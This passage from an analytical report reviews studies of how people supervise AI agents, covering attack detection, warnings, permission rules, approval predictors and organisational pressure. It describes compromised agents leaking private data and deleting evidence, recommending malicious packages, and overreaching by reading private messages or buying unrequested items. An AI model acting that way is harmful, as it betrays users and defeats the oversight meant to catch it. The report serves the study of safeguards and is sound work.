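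Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of tasks. The rate across all the warning groups was 14.1%, which would be 43 of the 303 participants, yet 85 participants (about 28%) perceived an attack at least once. The published percentages fit 128 of 909 tasks overall (14.1%) and 47 of the 549 tasks done with only the disclaimer (8.6%).

The experiment also had no honest agents for comparison. Some people might have answered "unsure" about good work too, so even 8.6% may overstate how well they recognised attacks.

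On the other hand, people can avoid harm without noticing a manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some web tasks themselves and supervised recordings of an agent doing others, on sites designed to manipulate them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. Yet they avoided 14 of the 16 types of manipulation at least as often when supervising as when working alone, partly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. A participant in HAT-Lab could also have rejected a doctored result without reporting anything strange.

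Some attacks were hard to notice. The email agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence, which even an attentive person might miss. But hidden evidence can't explain every failure. The cover letter contained a visible oddity, and only 6.3% of people who saw just the disclaimer reported anything unusual about the letter.

Confidence and performance are also less directly comparable than they seem, because before the tasks Li and colleagues asked whether people could spot errors or unexpected behaviour, not deliberate attacks. Still, confident participants were no better than others at noticing attacks (8.0% compared with 8.9%).

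Li and colleagues also describe a gap between awareness and action. People rated the medical attack 4.33 out of 5 for severity but noticed only 7.3% of such attacks. However, in the paper's example of a severity question, people learn that the agent's output was manipulated before they rate the attack, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean they were aware of the danger while they worked.

### Six cognitive failure modes

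From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that they believe made people susceptible:

- *Task-focused tunnelling*: people concentrate on the job and have no attention left for security. One IT professional missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".
- *Partial verification*: people check a few results and trust the rest. One student looked at the first few matches and, finding them correct, trusted the agent with the others.
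- *Utility override*: people accept a known risk because the agent is so useful. One participant had security concerns but was impressed by how much manual work agents could save.
- *Transparency preference*: people take a warning as a sign that the system is well made. One expert said a warning had improved their "overall sense of safety".
- *Algorithmic adherence*: people assume that an agent that performs well is also safe, and leave the judgement to it. One participant thought users need only supply their information and AI would do the rest.
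- *Vigilance degradation*: good experiences make people less careful. One teacher used to think AI needed checking two or three times, but found that "this was just fine".

These patterns are plausible, but the comments are weak evidence that the patterns caused the failures. People can't always explain why they missed something, and Li and colleagues don't report how many participants showed each pattern. The tutorial also encouraged participants to concentrate on the task, which may have caused some of the tunnelling.

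Li and colleagues suggest that the patterns reinforce one another: people check a useful agent less, trust it more as it keeps succeeding, and eventually stop judging its work at all. This could well happen over months, but the participants spent less than half an hour on the tasks, and the comments used to illustrate the sequence don't show one person going through all of it.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that vigilance fades. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, an error that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The difference held up after adjustment for task difficulty, though the second figure comes from just six people.

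Participants were highly confident about 79% of the silent defects they missed. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself rather than more careful checking.

### How strong is the evidence about experts?

Li and colleagues report that people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed fewer attacks than other participants. They call this the expert's paradox and suggest that experts check the agent's output but take the process behind it for granted.

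| Warning | Experts who noticed | Others who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The gap is in the same direction in all three rows, but Li and colleagues don't report a significance test for it. The percentages correspond to 44 of 357 tasks for experts and 84 of 552 for everyone else. A rough calculation that allows for the different warnings suggests that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if expertise made no difference.

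The most striking difference between experts and others came from the coding scenarios, but it involves very few people. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. That 8.1% is consistent with 3 people out of 37, so the gap would have disappeared if two or three experts had noticed. In the other coding scenario, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of the others noticed.

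The groups may not have faced equally difficult work either. Li and colleagues gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have done more of these tasks, and the "others" in the coding scenarios were probably not beginners.

Programming skill clearly helped in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Python beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects were ordinary errors, not attacks, but participants had to examine the code to find them, and examining code should also help against some attacks.

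Familiarity with the subject also made people more suspicious of bad security advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people configured a computer with a chatbot that gave good advice on three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew, as when the chatbot discouraged them from locking the screen. Some may have followed the advice without trusting it, because the study's instructions told them to act on it.

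By contrast, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) found that a poisoned coding assistant made developers more likely to use insecure code, regardless of their security expertise. This supports the claim that expertise doesn't guarantee safety, but not that it makes people more vulnerable.

HAT-Lab's result for education is statistically stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. People under 35 noticed 9.4%, compared with 5.5% for older participants.

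In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found the opposite for both education and age. They showed 205 people correct AI answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with persuasive ones. On a seven-point scale, people with a master's degree trusted the wrong answers 0.59 points less than the correct ones, while the least educated trusted them 0.19 points less. The difference was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 points for those over 65.

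The studies measured different things, and judging an explained answer differs from supervising an agent. But Fan and colleagues could compare people's reactions to right and wrong answers, whereas in HAT-Lab, younger or less educated participants might have been more willing to say "unsure" about anything.

### Scepticism and past experience

People who noticed an attack in HAT-Lab had started with slightly less trust in AI, averaging 3.68 out of 5 against 3.96 for everyone else. They were also more likely to have heard of or experienced problems with AI (81% compared with 65%). Li and colleagues attribute their success to a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what an agent does.

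The evidence for a lasting habit is mixed. In a study by Li and colleagues, the groups with high and low initial trust each noticed about 8% of attacks. Participants who said they often checked AI output did no better than those who said they checked it less.

People's behaviour during the task seems to matter more. Participants who said they had relied on their own judgement when assessing the agent's work noticed 19.6% of attacks. By subtraction, the others noticed about 10.8%. The study did not assign participants to use their own judgement, so they may have started doing so because something already looked wrong.

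That problem is more serious for HAT-Lab's two strongest predictors. Participants noticed 23.2% of attacks when they reported low trust in the agent's work, compared with 7.0% otherwise. They noticed 24.3% when the work didn't match their expectations, compared with 6.9% otherwise. But Li and colleagues collected both ratings after the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered them. Calling work unexpected is also very close to saying that something about it is unusual.

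Experience with a problem might help people recognise similar ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated failures as easier to notice if they had encountered them before. However, users who missed a failure would count as never having encountered it. Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so experience with minor faults may not prepare people well for a serious attack.

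### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that reassure

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. A disclaimer appeared once, at the start, and only 24% of the people who received it remembered it. A reminder appeared with every response from the agent. An alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

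Participants noticed 8.6% of attacks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. Participants who saw the alert still reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the tasks, even though the alert may have given them an idea of what to consider unusual.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of these differences. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. They don't explain the change, so the groups may not have been comparable.

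The alert helped much more in some scenarios than in others:

| Scenario | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues think the effort of checking explains this. People can quickly look over a letter or follow up a search result, but they need much longer to check travel prices or decide whether an email is genuine. Their explanation seems likely, though the scenarios also differed in other ways, and each alert percentage probably comes from only about 20 people.

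If a warning said only "this message may be unsafe", the shop's developer would have to reread the whole message and perhaps the log behind it. If the alert highlighted the password in the outgoing text, the developer could see the problem in seconds. Such an alert needs software that can find the password. The software in HAT-Lab had an advantage because every task contained an attack, whereas in ordinary work some alerts would be false.

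Some warnings also made people trust the agent more. This was especially common among participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack, apparently because they took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. Their trust became less well calibrated, since the agent had been compromised.

Participants who received alerts rated the experience as pleasant, but those who missed the attacks gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96). Li and colleagues take the positive ratings as a sign that people value useful interruptions, although the alerts had failed to help the group that rated the experience highest.

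Even a good alert may matter less than the choice of model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with the success rates found by Dziemian and colleagues. Against the weakest model, 85 attempts would succeed, and operators would miss about 78 with the disclaimer or 64 with the alert. Against the strongest, 5 would succeed, so operators could miss at most 5. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different attacks and the competitors knew more about their targets than most real attackers would.

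### Practice in the simulator

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can be deceived safely and learn from the experience. Of the participants who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future.

That figure measures what participants said they intended to do. It doesn't show whether they were better protected, because Li and colleagues didn't test anyone again later. Participants had also just taken part in an experiment about AI safety, which makes "yes" the obvious answer. The figure also leaves out people who noticed nothing, who need the training most.

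In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects before seeing how their first three solutions turned out and 51.4% afterwards, though their confidence hardly changed. This improvement is more encouraging than a promise to be careful, but every participant received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks.

Training against phishing has a longer record. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received simulated phishing emails and immediate feedback over a year. The rate at which they fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

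Even measured behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that click records mix lasting differences between people with changes in their behaviour. Companies also often assign training to people who click, so those who receive it were already more vulnerable.

Researchers could avoid that problem by randomly choosing who uses an agent simulator. They would also need to include honest work in the later test to identify people who had merely learned to distrust everything.

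## Rules set in advance and rules learned from past choices

Operators who are tired of approval requests can reduce them without turning off every check. They can write standing rules, for example letting the import agent read any log but never delete a price table. They can also use software that predicts their decisions from earlier ones and requests approval only when a prediction is uncertain. Either method works only if the rule or prediction matches what the operator would want after thinking about it.

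### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing a trip plan. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages.

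Each participant used one of three systems:

- *Per-action approval* (34 people): they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automated review* (44 people): a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- *Own rules* (35 people): before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

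| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the individual actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. The first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the second did not. Almost all the necessary actions went ahead whichever system people used.

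The automated review in this experiment blocked nothing and passed every overreach action to a person, so its 53.9% measures how people answered requests, not how well a model can stop an agent.

The rules also saved little time. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering requests, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the rules. People would write their rules only once, so the saving would probably grow over several days.

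### Where the overreach got through

The 35 people with their own rules faced 245 overreach actions between them. The rules led to these outcomes:

| Rule that applied | Went ahead | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Never | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ask | 133 | 66 | 199 |
| Total | 148 | 97 | 245 |

Together, the "allow" and "never" rules blocked twice as many overreach actions as they let through. The "ask" rules were less effective because participants approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval and 46.1% under automated review. If they had approved only 40.3%, their rules would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did.

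They were more willing to approve each of the seven actions. For example, 17 of 23 let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people who approved every action.

Some of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no requests to read messages, so a more permissive group answered them. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

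Receiving fewer requests doesn't explain it either, since people with automated review received about as many. Perhaps participants who had just written four rules felt they had already dealt with the main risks. Others may have taken a request as a sign that their rule was working. Yan did not ask people why they approved actions, so both explanations are guesses.

The experiment can't isolate one cause because the systems differed in several ways. People with their own rules had thought about categories beforehand, received a different mix of requests, and received those requests because of their own choices. A further experiment could use the same four "ask" rules for everyone, but have only half the participants choose the rules themselves. Any difference in approvals would then come from choosing the rules.

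Recruitment was also uneven, because Yan added participants only to the group with its own rules after the first round of random assignment. The initial random sample had just 16 people in that group, but the gap from per-action approval was even larger in that sample, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result.

### Stating a preference and committing to it

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. An "ask" rule shows that the operator prefers to decide case by case, but only "allow" and "never" rules commit the operator to an answer before the agent acts.

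People often had a firm preference but did not set a rule to match it. Before the simulated day, they judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, someone who set their own rules had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both. They set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in 10 of the other 11.

When asked for permission, participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. The earlier questions included a reminder that the participant hadn't asked for the action, whereas the later request was worded only as something like "Read your private messages". People may have changed their minds partly because they no longer had that reminder.

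Choosing "ask" can still make sense when a category is broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Participants' "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

Broad categories are only part of the explanation. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although none of the day's tasks required it and a "never" rule would not have interfered with any task. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was reasonable if they expected to judge later requests well. But they then approved about 70% of the requests for private information.

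Participants would probably not have noticed the weaker protection. They reported high control under all three systems, with no reliable difference between them.

Even a firm rule depends on software recognising the actions it covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% that they should have left alone. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked by hand, so it did not include these errors.

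### Rules in real settings files

Developers who use coding agents every day seem much more willing to set rules in advance, mostly permissive ones. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule by hand to allow shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, for example with a rule covering every command that starts with `python`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule like this lets the agent delete files or read passwords using Python.

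The wording suggests that both figures are shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a broad one. If the figures are instead shares of the people who wrote rules, about half did.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with Yan's participants, who wrote their rules before they had seen any requests. A developer has probably answered many requests to run Python commands before writing a rule about Python. By then the developer has felt the burden of answering them, while the harm from a broad rule is still hypothetical. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules during automated review, but they take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

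Written limits on agents seem to be rare in the files that projects share. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public projects on GitHub. Only 31 (0.5%) declared what the agent was permitted to do. By comparison, 33% of the files that control automated builds and tests on GitHub declared permissions.

This doesn't show that 99.5% of these agents ran without limits, because a developer may keep permission settings on their own machine and many of the shared files contain general instructions for the agent. Madatha also calls the result only indicative because the formats vary and the search program was fragile. Six of the program's 37 initial matches were false, and it may have missed real ones.

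The same study gives some reason to worry about rules going out of date. In it, 58% of the agent files had never changed since someone added them. Most were only a few months old, but developers revised them less often than the build files even after allowing for age.

### Predicting a person's decisions

If people write few useful rules, software might infer their preferences from their past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* bases such a predictor on a survey of 205 users. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight. For each piece of data a tool requested, they chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

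Their answers depended on several features of the situation:

- *Area of life*: they chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data.
- *Tool*: within travel, they chose it 43.9% of the time for the calendar and 17.8% for cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.
- *Type of data*: they largely agreed about sharing their music history but split almost evenly over account passwords.
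- *Apparent need*: they shared unnecessary data 78% of the time if they thought the task required it, and 38% if they realised it did not.

Individuals were often consistent within one area of life, and many resembled other participants. The predictor uses both patterns:

1. The researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people.
2. A recommendation system, similar to those that suggest films, found people with similar past choices and used them to guess the user's answers.
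3. The system passed its most confident guesses to a language model. It left out the others because including them had made the predictions worse.
4. The model also received the user's own past decisions and a short description of their age, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
5. Given a new request, the model predicted whether the user would share the data and stated its confidence.

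The researchers then tested the predictor on questions they had kept out of the user's history. A query is one task for the assistant and may involve several decisions about data.

| Past queries available | Correct predictions | Data wrongly shared, out of all data the user would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

One to four past queries improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, from a low baseline of 66.9%. People had agreed to share in 69.3% of these decisions, so a program that always answered "share" would have been more accurate than the baseline, while sharing everything people wanted to withhold. Wrongly shared data is therefore a better measure of protection than overall accuracy.

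In 1,000 decisions like these, users would want to withhold data about 307 times, and the predictor with the fullest history would wrongly share it in about 47 of those cases. If the predictor answers only when it is very confident, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it handles just 25.9% of requests and leaves the rest to the user.

The predictor was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time. In most of those errors, it withheld data the user would have shared, which is inconvenient but less harmful than disclosing data against the user's wishes.

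Leaving out the "this time" answers, which made up more than half of the survey's answers, also made the problem easier. The 85.1% applies to decisions that people were ready to settle permanently, whereas Yan's participants left four-fifths of their rules open.

People's stated attitudes are a poor substitute for a record of their choices. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 people from five studies, including this survey, but none of their past decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers, though this was a harder test because most questions had four or five possible answers. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people's choices differed from them.

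### What a past approval records

A system that predicts people's decisions needs data on their past choices, but someone may have approved a request because they were tired or in a hurry, rather than because they wanted to allow it. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, by itself, count as evidence that someone wants the same decision made for them in future.

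Suppose the shop's developer would refuse 10 of 100 requests after reading them carefully, but reads only half and approves the rest. The record will show about 5 refusals and 95 approvals. A predictor could match this record and still approve about 5 actions that the developer would have refused. Comparing its predictions with more of the developer's clicks would not reveal the error. The developer would also have fewer chances to correct the predictor as it handled more of the requests.

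This objection still applies despite the 85.1% accuracy. Participants had first answered questions meant to make them think about privacy, and nobody was interrupting their work. Even then, 97% shared unnecessary data at least once, so a predictor that accurately copied these choices would share too much.

The latest design keeps the user's approval as a final step. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes predicting which actions a user would accept and presenting them as a batch. The model also accounts for permissions that depend on other permissions. For instance, an agent may need permission to fill a basket and use a credit card before it can place an order. If the user would allow the basket with probability 0.9, the card with probability 0.6, and the order, given both, with probability 0.8, the model multiplies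 the three and gives the order a probability of about 0.43.

This prevents the model from predicting that a user would allow a purchase but not the use of the card it requires. The underlying estimates can still be wrong, and a user who has stopped reading could approve the whole batch with one click.

Yan suggests that software use repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, which the user must confirm. If a developer keeps approving messages to one supplier, the software could offer to allow messages to that supplier while still asking about new recipients. The developer might confirm the rule without thinking, but the agent still couldn't write to new recipients without asking.

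### Limiting what software infers

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that turns a single approval into a bounded rule. If the import agent asks to search a supplier's folder, an ordinary "always allow" might cover every later search, including one through the developer's private files. ConLeash instead lets the developer choose whether the approval covers one file, the folder or a wider area.

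It records where the approved action's data comes from, where the data goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. A later action goes ahead without a request only if it stays within the approved limits on all four. Another search of the supplier's folder would go ahead, but a search of the whole home directory or a deletion in the supplier's folder would trigger a new request.

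Operators can also set absolute bans that override any earlier approval, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash keeps track of sensitive data when the agent compresses it, so the agent can't get around the ban by emailing an archive. A language model describes each action in ConLeash's terms, and fixed logic then compares the description with the rules, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision.

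In a study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered a whole tool. This suggests that people are more willing to set lasting rules when the rules are narrow, and that Yan's broad categories may have led participants in that study to choose "ask". But the ConLeash study was small, and 13 of the 16 participants had said they normally used "always allow" just to dismiss requests. Some may have done the same with ConLeash, though its limits would have reduced the risk.

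ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans that participants wrote in ordinary language, but it could not interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval, while a system that grants permission for a whole tool flagged none. The researchers counted these actions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. The result shows that ConLeash applies that definition reliably, but many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. Each flagged action also becomes another request, which the operator may approve as readily as Yan's participants did.

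*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent of the same name that uses a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to check in. The agent keeps firm limits, such as never writing to the folder that configures the live system, separate from what it learns. The software enforces those limits no matter how many similar actions the developer has approved.

For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it touches security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. Actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary. Hedwig asks the developer first only when an action scores below 0.20, so most of its learning affects what the developer can review afterwards.

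Developers can inspect what Hedwig has learned and withdraw its trust in one area without resetting the rest. This is unusual among research designs. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted.

The fatigue objection still applies to part of Hedwig's design. If a developer approves at least 90% of proposals, Hedwig infers that they want fewer interruptions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, so if Hedwig's users behaved similarly, most would pass this threshold whether or not they read the proposals. However, Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes, and it still checks in about security-sensitive files.

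Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only on invented decision histories. After learning from a "cautious" developer's history, it checked in with the developer about all four changes that a language model judged to need it, and about two that did not. After learning from a "permissive" developer's history, it checked in four times when no check was needed. These results come from single runs on two small programming tasks. The researchers plan a study with real developers. It could compare what Hedwig learns from decisions made early in a session with what it learns from those made after dozens of requests.

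## Pressure, confidence and responsibility inside organisations

The shop's developer chooses the import agent's task, gives it a password and deals with whatever goes wrong. In a large company, different people do these things. At a retail chain, for example, a sales director might want the agent running in every branch before Christmas. A security manager would assess the risk, an engineer would connect the agent to the price database, and branch staff would work with the results. Each of them can assume that somebody else has limited what the agent can access.

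### How security experts decide on autonomy

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, studied how people in the security manager's position make this kind of decision. They interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. Most were managers, and they averaged 15 years in the field. Asked how independently AI should carry out security tasks, they described a decision with two stages:

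1. They considered the task and their trust in AI. For the task, they asked whether AI or a person was better suited to it and how urgent it was. Their trust depended on their experience with AI, whether they could understand its results and whether a person could oversee it.
2. They then weighed benefit against risk. The benefit was whatever AI offered over having a person do the work. The risk depended on how often AI made errors, how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

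The outcome was one of five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | Where experts would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Prepares information for a person | Drafting a security policy |
| Human approval | Proposes an action and waits | Isolating machines in a major incident |
| Human veto | Acts unless a person objects | Actions with serious or lasting consequences |
| Execute and inform | Acts, then reports | Configuring firewalls |
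| Full automation | Acts without reporting each action | Distributing and checking user privileges |

Experts preferred the AI to act too soon rather than too late if an attack would be damaging and the AI's response could be reversed. By the same reasoning, the chain's security manager might let the agent rerun an import without approval, because a backup can restore the prices, but require approval for emails to suppliers.

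Experts treated distributing user privileges, one of the examples in the table, as routine work. That looks doubtful, because a mistake there could give an agent or an attacker access to much more valuable systems.

Most of these decisions were hypothetical, because few of the experts' daily tasks involved AI. Use has since grown quickly. According to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, the share of IT and security professionals actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year. Still, in a survey by the security company Darktrace, only 14% of respondents let AI take corrective action alone in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. Security leaders also seem more willing to endorse autonomy than to adopt it. In Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026), 84% of 100 leaders agreed that agents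 should do first-level security work, but only 22% were ready to automate its basic tasks.

The framework describes an expert who is free to weigh the options. It leaves out factors such as a sales director's deadline and who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

### Approval under pressure

The security company TrendAI (2026) surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers and found that 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called their concerns "extreme" but said competition and internal demand had overridden them. The 67% is not the share who approved an agent they thought unsafe, because the question covered all kinds of AI and people can feel pressure without giving in to it.

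Salerno and colleagues found that a deadline can make an individual developer stop reading. In a company, the person who sets the deadline may also outrank the person who assesses the risk. A sales director can see exactly what a late launch would cost, whereas a breach might never happen or might become another department's problem.

The person who decides whether to deploy an agent is often also responsible for delivering the project. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, conducted for Cequence, which sells protection for software interfaces and agents. Chief information or technology officers approved agents for production in 54.5% of organisations, and chief security officers in 15.8%. A technology chief may judge security well, but has more to lose from a delay than a security chief does.

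Companies do resist, however. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security* reports a survey by Aikido, another security company, in which 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year. The figure was 98% among teams that released software several times a day. The headline's "halted" is too strong, because the 76% includes organisations that only restricted their projects. The article gives no sample size.

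Other surveys had similar results. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 250 senior security professionals by Apono, which sells access controls. According to CIO Influence, 98% of respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added reviews or reduced the projects' scope. In the Cequence survey, 67.8% of respondents had seen a review delay or stop a deployment, but only 2.5% had paused deployment altogether.

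These results are compatible with TrendAI's, because a manager can approve an agent under pressure and restrict it later. Aikido's figure combines reviews before launch, which can prevent excessive access, with rollbacks, which happen after the agent has already had it. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller of 1Password, which sells password and access management, says the usual order is "deployment first, governance retrofit, incident, actual policy".

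Pressure can also lead to disuse. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The company rated staff on a five-level scale of AI "maturity", and one engineer said it was pushing people towards level four. But it hadn't given them clear rules about compliance. A programme manager had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything".

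Others used AI but limited how they used it. One engineer removed most of the data before using AI and treated it as little more than an advanced search engine. A test manager avoided more advanced uses because she thought a mistake would be more dangerous for a tester's job than for an architect's. The interviews covered a single company and AI tools in general, but they suggest that staff who expect to take the blame may restrict an agent more than the company intends, even as the company urges them to use it.

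### Agents that nobody approved

Staff who have been told to use agents may do so without an approved method. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports a survey of 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. Of the developers, 65% said their companies expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

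Some of the others probably improvised. In an earlier survey of 5,200 office workers in six countries, 1Password (2025) found that the share who admitted using unapproved AI tools ranged from 25% in the US to 30% in Singapore. Those figures cover chatbots as well as agents, and some people probably didn't admit their use. TrendAI also links unapproved tools to rollouts ordered from above, which leave security teams reacting to decisions others have made.

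An unapproved agent can arise within software that an organisation already uses. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells security for agents. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. Respondents most commonly said these had emerged in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), and 40% named online software with built-in automation. The chain's engineer might add a model to an existing script without thinking of this as deploying an agent, and so never ask for approval.

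### Borrowed credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as a password or key, to reach the price database. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Of those surveyed, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said theirs let agents operate under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. Organisations could use more than one of these methods.

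If the chain's engineer lets the agent use their own account, the agent can open the customer records because the engineer can. The logs may then show that the engineer opened them. In the Aembit survey, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

Borrowing an account is tempting because it avoids the work of setting up credentials, which took between one and ten days of engineering for a typical agent at 43% of organisations. Agents also often get access directly from the IT department, without the manager's approval that a person would need, according to research by the identity company SailPoint reported in AIwire (2025).

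Giving an agent the same access as its user can be a useful limit. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed agent whose access matched each user's permissions, which should stop employees from using it to see data they couldn't open themselves. But a user's permissions often allow far more than the agent's task requires.

In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the work ended, and 41% of respondents said agents at their company were accessing unapproved data. Atwell's claim that agents access roughly twice as much as companies allow is based on a chart comparing the kinds of data agents are allowed to access with the kinds they can access in practice. The chart doesn't show that agents read twice as much data.

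### Confidence without checks

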